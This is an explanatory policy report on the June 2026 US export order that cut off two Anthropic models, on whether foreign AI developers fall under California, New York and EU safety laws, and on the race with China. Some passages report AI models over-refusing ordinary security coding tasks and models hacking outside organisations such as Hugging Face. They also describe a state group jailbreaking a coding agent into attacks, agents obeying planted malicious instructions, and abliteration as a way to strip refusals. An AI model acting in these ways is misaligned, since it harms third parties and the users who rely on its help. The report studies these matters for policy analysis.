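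Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Checking who logged in would not have been enough, because a company in Texas might have built Fable 5 into an internal tool that a Canadian contractor used, or into software that sent requests without anyone choosing the model. Customers who used the models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

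Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored that model to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Officials could evidently get a similar result with a request. The same day, another American developer released new models to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

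The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards.

### Whether remote access is an export

The government cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the goods or technology will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

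Mayer Brown found problems with both legal grounds. The 2018 law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, which the letter did not identify. The military-intelligence regulation concerns named countries, but the order covered all foreigners. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knew of no precedent for using that worry to justify a ban that included Canadians.

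Both grounds also required the government to treat using a model as exporting it. A customer who asks Fable 5 to check some code gets back text, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software over a network was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the agency's website in June 2026. The Diffusion Rule had followed the same approach, restricting where weights could be stored but putting no new limits on using models through apps or programming interfaces.

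The government could have argued that those opinions concerned ordinary software. A program that finds unknown flaws in a bank's systems and writes working attacks may give its user something closer to controlled technology than a spreadsheet program does. In that case, the controls might apply to the dangerous answers rather than to the model itself. Mayer Brown considered this narrower reading possible, and it would affect far fewer companies than a rule that treats every foreign login as an export.

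The Remote Access Security Act was already before Congress in June and raised doubts about BIS's authority for this order, as it later did about BIS's authority over rented chips. The November rule on rented chips was more conventional because it requires licences for physical shipments to data centres.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The order's withdrawal may leave the court with little to decide, in which case the next developer to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty. Mayer Brown pointed out that BIS could instead use its temporary category for items not yet on its control list to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that every developer would know the limit in advance.

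### What the order could prevent

Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. A control on weights would not have stopped this campaign, because the attackers used the American model over the internet and never needed its weights.

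In June 2026, no downloadable model was a perfect substitute for the best American models. Even Kimi K3, released the following month, failed at the hardest stage of the British and American hacking tests. Denying an attacker access to the best American models could therefore have hindered them for some months.

The evidence for this order looks much weaker, at least by Anthropic's account. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the bugs, found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic says other public models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which foreigners could still use. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But if GPT-5.5 could do everything in the demonstration, the order did not keep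 those abilities from anyone.

Nationality was also a poor way to find attackers. The group behind the 2025 campaign used ordinary commercial accounts, and the distillation campaigns used thousands of fake ones. A foreign intelligence service would have been very unlikely to identify itself when signing up. Even if Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality, the order would have blocked honest foreigners first, and it would not have stopped American criminals.

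When a product's safeguards fail, the natural response is to recall it from everyone until someone fixes it, and the June order had roughly that effect by accident. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, stop all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Officials and the company agreed more than the dispute suggested about who should have the power to stop a release, but they disagreed about how much evidence that should require.

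The shutdown also took the models away from defenders. Companies that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems could not do so for two weeks. The exemption for operators of critical infrastructure reduced the harm, but only for American organisations. Foreign hospitals and banks run much of the same software and had to wait for Fable 5.

### The reaction abroad

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, make the broadest case against such orders. They think the United States is wrong to believe it can stay ahead by denying its best models to others. In their view, when Washington shows that it can cut off overnight a commercial model that hundreds of millions of people depend on, it gives foreign governments and companies a reason to look for alternatives, and the easiest to find are open Chinese models.

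They also argue that such a ban harms American laboratories. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States trained abroad, according to a count they cite from the research group MacroPolo, and up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. Many of those people are now citizens, so the order did not affect them, but it locked some of Anthropic's own engineers out of the company's best model for two weeks.

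Graylin and Rosenwasser cite three product launches as evidence of lost trust, and say that all three were responses to American policy. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

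The order might have changed the slogans or the launch dates, but it can't plausibly explain the models themselves. Large models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have built GLM-5.2 before it could have known about the order, and Rio's developers can hardly have adapted Qwen in two days. Sakana's slogan shows that the company thought customers worried about export controls, but not that anyone switched.

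Their market figures don't isolate the effect either. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the June order. Price is at least as likely a cause, and people who use a routing service switch models unusually readily. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, but a good free model would attract a country with a modest budget even if that country completely trusted Washington.

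Businesses lost a service in the middle of their work, and one of them sued. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The American defence contractor Palantir, which also has a commercial interest, advised customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". These reactions show that trust suffered. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figures on whether foreign customers left after 12 June and stayed away after 1 July, which would be needed to measure how much business American developers lost.

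### Countries without frontier models

All 50 of the highest-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China, and those two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Other countries buy access or download weights. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives foreign buyers some protection, but in June 2026 a legal order overrode that commercial interest within hours. Governments can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

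Woodward and Rogoyski don't think these countries should try to train frontier models. They cite projections that training one will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and countries would have to spend more every year to keep up. Much of what countries call sovereign AI is also only partly independent. About 70 per cent of the national projects in one index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

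They recommend several layers of protection instead. Governments should negotiate guarantees of access, run open-weight models on their own machines, share computing centres with neighbours, train and keep skilled people, and go on fixing ordinary security weaknesses. Important organisations should have two suppliers, preferably one from each frontier country. They should also keep the weights of an open-weight model on local machines as a reserve, and regularly practise switching to it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave American national-security agencies similar instructions, telling them to use diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

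| Form of independence | Approximate cost, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Running open or licensed models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign service |
| Legal control over data and the right to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Adapting open models to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers |
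| Testing models and training people | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |
| Training frontier models | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Dependence on foreign developers, though not on foreign chips |

The United Kingdom is a good test case because it is rich and has strong researchers but hosts no independent frontier developer. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company owns its models. The British government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030. Its largest AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, enough for roughly 3,000 to 4,000 modern chips at the power use Woodward and Rogoyski give for large clusters.

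A machine of that size could run perhaps 40 to 60 copies of Kimi K3, which needs at least 64 chips per copy, if it did nothing else. Each copy can serve many users at once, so Britain could probably keep its most sensitive government work going after a cut-off, but the machine could not support the whole economy. Training a new model would be harder. If the chips performed like H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the same machine would need two to three years for a single training run of 10^26 operations.

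The reserve has weaknesses. Kimi K3 is Chinese, and a British ministry might hesitate to put it on a sensitive network. It is weakest at the most advanced hacking tasks, where defenders most need to match attackers. Future Chinese models may stay closed. The US government could also interfere. In July 2026, after reports that it might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies lobbied against the idea. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, the French developer Mistral and others published a joint statement defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country should store the weights it wants to rely on while it can still get them lawfully.

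Britain cannot buy guaranteed access to the newest American models. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost access to it on 12 June along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic. They want allies to seek advance consultation, exemptions for friendly countries and published criteria for any restriction. Such promises would help in ordinary times, but a government that believes it faces an emergency may break them.

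The harm from a long cut-off depends on how far rival models lag behind American ones, which also limits what the United States can deny its rivals. In late 2026, a country that lost all American models but had the chips to run the best Chinese one would have fallen back by about three months in general ability, and by six or seven months in cybersecurity if it relied on GLM-5.3. That loss would be serious for a security agency but tolerable for most businesses. In June, the lack of warning hurt businesses most, and a reserve model that they have practised using would solve most of that problem.

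## Safety laws when the models come from abroad

A business that keeps a Chinese open-weight model in reserve is relying on a developer that may have no legal duties to the business's own safety regulators. California, New York and the European Union all have laws that set duties for developers of the most powerful models, and none exempts foreign developers. Each law's effect on a laboratory in Beijing depends on how it defines the developers it covers and whether it can be enforced against a foreign company.

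### How a law picks out developers

Lawmakers have mostly identified risky models by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. Developers can predict that number before training starts, and there is no agreed test of danger to replace it. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set it ten times higher, at 10^26. The two states also impose most duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. For a law to apply, the developer also needs some connection to the territory, such as sales there.

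A compute threshold is better suited to regulating the first company to reach a capability than those that follow, because later companies can reach it with less compute. If training becomes four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^25 after one year and about 6 × 10^24 after two, which is below both thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists DeepSeek V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, so even some leading American models may have fallen below the American threshold.

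### California and New York

California's legislature passed its first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train such a model. They would have had to identify a Chinese laboratory that rented that much computing in California, even if the laboratory ignored the bill's other rules.

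Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Three months later DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold.

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says that the successor, SB 53, also covers only large frontier developers. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold but relies on disclosure. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people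 or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California requires developers to publish their transparency reports, whereas the EU has them report to regulators.

Smaller companies above the compute threshold have lighter duties. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. They can include these facts in a model card, the summary that developers usually publish with a model. Only large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

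Z.ai would currently count as small. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and reports that it has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, Z.ai would pass $500 million during 2028 and become a large developer in 2029, if it had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by then. Alibaba would qualify immediately, because the law counts the whole group's revenue.

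SB 53 has no territorial test. It applies to any "person" who has trained a frontier model, so a court would probably look for a connection to the state, such as sales to Californians. Even if California won a penalty, it could collect only from assets within reach of American courts, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's public penalties. Alibaba does business in the United States and would have something to lose by ignoring a judgment, but a laboratory with no American office or bank account could ignore it.

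New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that it closely tracks California's law. It does state a territorial test, which covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A copy of a Chinese model on a server in Manhattan could meet that test even if its developer never did business in New York, but the developer would still hold the duties.

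JD Supra notes that the December 2025 version also covered models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost above $5 million. This was the only clause in any of these laws aimed at the way followers catch up. It would have been hard to use, because New York would have had to prove the distillation and the developer would also have had to have spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The amended definition, which IRMI sets out, counts training operations the same way as California's.

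### The European Union

The EU AI Act is the most explicit about covering foreign companies. It applies to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, test the model against attacks, secure it, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note. Providers that publish a model's weights are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork but must still meet all the systemic-risk duties.

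A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can order a model off the market. A company that wants European customers has good reason to comply. If a company publishes its model's weights and earns nothing in Europe, the Commission would have to put pressure on the websites and cloud companies that distribute the model, and it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

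Sometimes the duties pass to a European company. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the European market and a company builds the model into a product sold there anyway, that company counts as the provider. So does a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute, though few will use that much. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing models for national use, calculates a total of 4.6 × 10^23 operations across its own training stages for the larger model and concludes that the model is well outside the systemic-risk tier.

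### One Chinese model under every law

The AI Diffusion Rule's formula, 6ND, roughly estimates training compute from the number of weights in a model (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D). For sparse models, N includes only the weights active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) follows this convention in its estimates for open models.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
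|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Not on its model card | 10^25 at 16 trillion tokens, 10^26 at 160 trillion |

V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3 per cent below the European threshold, but the estimate covers only pre-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then using them to teach the final model. The EU counts cumulative training compute, so V4-Pro would exceed the threshold if these later stages added even 3.1 per cent. That seems very likely, though the Commission would need DeepSeek's own records to prove it.

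Whether K3 crosses the compute thresholds depends on how many tokens it was trained on, which Moonshot's model card omits. If Moonshot used as many tokens as for *Kimi K2* (2025), K3's pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations. If it used as many as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, pre-training took 2.1 × 10^25. To reach 10^26 in pre-training, Moonshot would have needed ten times K2's data. K3 is therefore probably above the European threshold and below the American one, although it nearly matched the frontier models on general tests in July.

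Now suppose a software company in Texas or Germany downloads K3 and runs it for customers.

| Law | Moonshot, the developer | The company hosting K3 | Its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nothing, if K3 is below 10^26 | Nothing for running K3 | Nothing |
| SB 53 | Nothing, if K3 is below 10^26 | Nothing | Nothing |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nothing, if K3 is below 10^26 | Nothing | Nothing |
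| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties, if K3 is above 10^25 and on the European market | The provider's duties only if it modifies K3 heavily, or sells it in Europe after Moonshot has excluded that market | Rules for particular uses, such as hiring |

These laws therefore impose no duties on anyone in the United States. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* observed that the RAISE Act, before its final amendments, did not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. SB 53 doesn't either. Even if training K3 had taken more than 10^26 operations, Moonshot would probably count as a small developer, and its model card already supplies several of the facts that California would require. The card reports dozens of scores for reasoning, coding, office work and vision, but no assessment of catastrophic risk, which a small developer would not have to provide.

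The host could also remove K3's safeguards without becoming a frontier developer. California's definition requires a person to have used more than 10^26 operations, and removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. *Thomson* reports one trial of the technique, known as abliteration, on a small model. The trial ran for 15 minutes on eight chips and used about a two-millionth of the European threshold.

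Moonshot has kept some control over K3's American hosts through its licence. The licence, quoted in Willison (2026), requires any company that sells models as a service and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day he wrote. A large American host therefore has to negotiate financial terms with Moonshot, but neither California nor New York requires it to take any safety measures.

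### Safeguards at home and abroad

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their working material. The commerce secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI therefore had an interest in the outcome, though its choice of questions is unlikely to explain an 86-point gap.

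The newer results are more mixed. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking. Even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks without stating a criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and more fully than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Kimi K3 also did not refuse offensive hacking work.

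CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact. Anyone who hosts the weights can remove those refusals, so CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. People who host American open-weight models can remove their refusals too. The best closed models also have separate programs that screen requests and answers on the company's own servers, and customers cannot switch these off.

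None of this measures the effect of safety laws, because CAISI ran its DeepSeek tests before SB 53 took effect and the American companies had built their safeguards voluntarily. SB 53 still doesn't set a minimum standard. It requires a large developer to follow its own safety plan, which the developer may weaken if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If customers moved to less restrictive Chinese models, an American company could lawfully weaken its own safeguards to compete.

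Safeguards that apply only to American models do least to stop people who are willing to switch. Someone whom Claude refuses can download GLM-5.2 or rent K3, so the refusal prevents harm only where the Chinese models aren't good enough. That limit was still important in July 2026, because K3 failed at the most advanced hacking tasks. Once an open model can do those tasks, refusals by American companies will mostly add inconvenience. The safeguards already hinder honest users. Moonshot AI reports that on its own set of 80 coding tasks, some of them about security, Claude Fable 5 refused one and passed 13 to a fallback, and that OpenAI's cyber safeguard stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on ten. Moonshot competes with both companies, but their customers can easily check whether they have the same trouble.

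California's drafters did prevent foreign models from weakening the law in one way. A developer may disregard the risk that its model gives out information already public in similar form, but only if the information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. An American company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that K3 gives the same one. The AI Diffusion Rule had made the opposite choice and tied its limit to the best open model.

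Domestic laws also cover dangers that arise inside the laboratory. SB 53 requires large developers to address the theft of their model weights and the possibility that a model they use internally escapes their control. Those precautions are just as useful in San Francisco when a Chinese rival is three months behind, but a similar accident could then happen in Beijing, where Californian law doesn't require such precautions.

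### The federal measures of 2026

Federal officials asked developers to cooperate instead of passing a law. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May to let CAISI test early versions of their models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a broader review. Ropes & Gray (2026) describe it as formally voluntary but a substantial effort to build institutions, with classified tests run by the National Security Agency.

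Officials use the tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define (Steptoe, 2026). The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licence or preclearance under these provisions. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models.

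A Chinese laboratory has little reason to volunteer for a review by an American intelligence agency, so the US government can test its models only when other outsiders can. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Moonshot's K3 four days before the date by which the company planned to release the weights. Defenders would have had no such notice if Moonshot had released the weights on the day it launched the model.

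The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also has limited reach abroad. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the Accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. An American accord can put evaluators into American laboratories, but Moonshot and DeepSeek would need Beijing's permission, and probably its encouragement, to admit them. Amodei also proposes a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, alongside coordination with China.

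Congress might replace the state laws before it extends them. Pillsbury (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft published the same week as the June order would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Overriding SB 53 would remove duties from OpenAI and Anthropic but change almost nothing for Moonshot, which now has few or no duties under that law.

### China's own rules

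China had binding rules for AI services before the United States did. Graylin and Rosenwasser list regulations on recommendation algorithms from 2021, on synthetic media from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public. By the end of 2025 more than 700 models had completed the process. The provider is responsible for what its model produces, and the CAC can fine it or suspend the service.

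The Chinese and American systems overlap too little to support the conclusion that Beijing already practises the caution that American companies said they were waiting for. The Chinese review covers any generative service for the public, regardless of its capability, and concentrates on what the service tells people in China. Under the 2024 technical standard for the assessment, examiners put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, which is expected to give acceptable answers to 90 per cent. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content. The 2023 measures exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't govern internal use. They also were not written for weights that a laboratory publishes for foreigners.

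CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company can therefore train a model to satisfy the CAC without changing much about how it behaves abroad. GLM-5.2 will write attacks, which is further evidence that passing through the Chinese system gives an American hospital little protection.

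On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could extend China's rules to training and internal use, which the filing system leaves out. But the agency announced a plan, not a draft law, and rules for domestic products would still not settle what a laboratory may publish abroad. The requirement to keep the most capable models closed, which MacCarthy reported China was moving towards, would matter more to other countries.

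### Rules for hosts, buyers and the market

The simplest way to reach a foreign model is to regulate the local companies that sell access to it. A state could require these hosts to screen for dangerous requests no matter who trained the model, since screening programs work on K3 as well as on Claude. It could enforce the rule because the hosts have assets that a court can seize. The rule would cover most use of K3, which is so large that most people who want to use it will have to rent it. CAISI could test each major model once and publish the result, so that seven hosts don't have to repeat the work.

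Such a rule would catch casual misuse, but a determined group could rent bare chips and run the weights itself. Lawmakers could revive SB 1047's customer checks for cluster operators and apply them to running models as well as training them. Those checks would burden many ordinary businesses and would not cover the smaller open models that fit on a single server. Duties on deployers, the companies that build a model into their own products, protect the deployer's customers from a faulty or easily hijacked agent but don't stop anyone who wants to cause harm.

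Governments can also refuse to buy foreign models. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Such bans protect official data but don't stop attackers from using the models. Bans based on test results also go out of date. For example, public hijacking attacks that worked on DeepSeek's agents never succeeded against GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. A purchasing rule based on current tests would be fairer and would press Chinese developers to improve. For the most sensitive agencies, a ban on models from particular countries is easier to defend, since no test can rule out behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden.

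A Just Security article recommends that the government gather more evidence on Chinese models and act directly to "degrade China's AI developers". Those aims conflict. Moonshot might submit a model for testing in return for access to American customers, but it has no reason to help a government that intends to cripple it whatever the tests find.

Washington or Brussels could make market access conditional on testing by forbidding hosts to sign a licence with Moonshot unless it had handed over the model for testing some weeks before publication. Moonshot would risk losing income if it refused, because it earns fees from large hosts as well as from its own service. The condition would work less well on a developer that gives its weights away without requiring large hosts to buy a licence. Italy met a similar limit in January 2025, when its data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop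 processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights.

China can enforce its own conditions more strictly because it controls its domestic internet, and its 2023 measures let officials block foreign services that break the rules. The United States and Europe could not do the same without filtering the internet, and even then one smuggled copy of the weights would be enough to get around the filter. A rule that applied before the weights were published would avoid this problem, but only the Chinese government can impose one on a model trained in Beijing.

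## Whether a country can slow down without being overtaken

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on OpenAI and Anthropic but few or none on the Chinese developer Moonshot. Opponents of such laws conclude that safety rules give China the lead. They believe that the most capable AI brings military and economic power, and that China will keep building it whatever the United States does. On this view, each month American developers spend on compliance brings Chinese developers a month closer, and a lost lead may be hard to win back.

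Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than impose European-style rules (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri 2025). Companies have lobbied with the same argument. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Some people who want regulation also accept the argument. Amodei told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down.

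### Three premises

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that it makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than hurried development destroys.

On the first premise, Abiri points to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese model there fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China.

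The record since then mostly supports Abiri, because Chinese laboratories have kept matching American models within months. This undermines the plan to win first and regulate afterwards, since a secure lead never comes. But the record doesn't show that a country can regulate without being overtaken, and David Sacks sees the narrow lead as a reason to regulate less.

Abiri's evidence on the second premise comes largely from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision and cut authorisation time by 40 per cent. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and gave the regulator more resources. These cases show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one. The more relevant comparison here is with no regulator at all, and a drug company that faced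 no review would be faster still.

One of Abiri's AI examples is more relevant. In 2023 the Chinese company Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators finished a security assessment. Abiri mentions the delay to show that Chinese developers also face rules, but it also shows that compulsory approval before release can take as long as the whole American lead. Most leading Chinese models later got through in weeks, so the delay probably had a lot to do with the approval system being new.

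The third premise is the hardest to test. By the autumn of 2026 there was plenty of evidence that fast development causes problems. OpenAI announced in July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Accidents also caused delays, so a steadier pace might have been just as fast. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

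Parrack also points out that a lead is worth little if somebody can steal the models behind it, and that American laboratories are not on track to protect theirs from a foreign state. A company that races ahead with weak security may advance China's research as well as its own.

None of this shows that the fear behind the third premise is unfounded. If China had a system that could disable American weapons, and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, the United States would be in real danger however carefully it had regulated its own companies. Deregulation would help only if it prevented that situation, and whether it could depends on how much the rules burden those companies.

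### What the rules cost

The blogger Scott Alexander estimates that cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He starts with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous behaviour, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so the testing would cost at most a thousandth as much.

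People at the laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the real figure closer to 1 per cent. He adds perhaps another 1 per cent for the rules that safety campaigners want next, such as outside audits. If training costs rise by 2 per cent, a model that would have been ten times as large as China's best would instead be about 9.8 times as large.

Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. At that rate, a 2 per cent rise in cost would set a country back three to six days. If he has underestimated the rise tenfold and it is 20 per cent, the delay would be one to two months, which would be serious for a country only about three months ahead.

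Alexander's arithmetic covers laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which add modestly to the cost of making a model. It doesn't cover rules for the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI. His example is a 2024 Colorado law that requires yearly impact assessments and gives people a right to appeal against decisions made with AI. He thinks such rules could do more damage in the contest with China, because China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster. The arithmetic also leaves out a pause, much stricter future laws, and any rule that makes developers wait, such as a compulsory 90-day delay, which would take time even though it might cost very little money.

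Alexander also compares safety rules with chip exports. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Large legal sales of advanced chips could cut the ratio to about two. He finds it odd that Sacks and others who fear a 1 per cent handicap from safety rules have supported such sales. The complaint is fair, though it shows their inconsistency more than a fault in their argument.

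### Pacing and Amodei's limit

The term "pacing" caught on in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The letter describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

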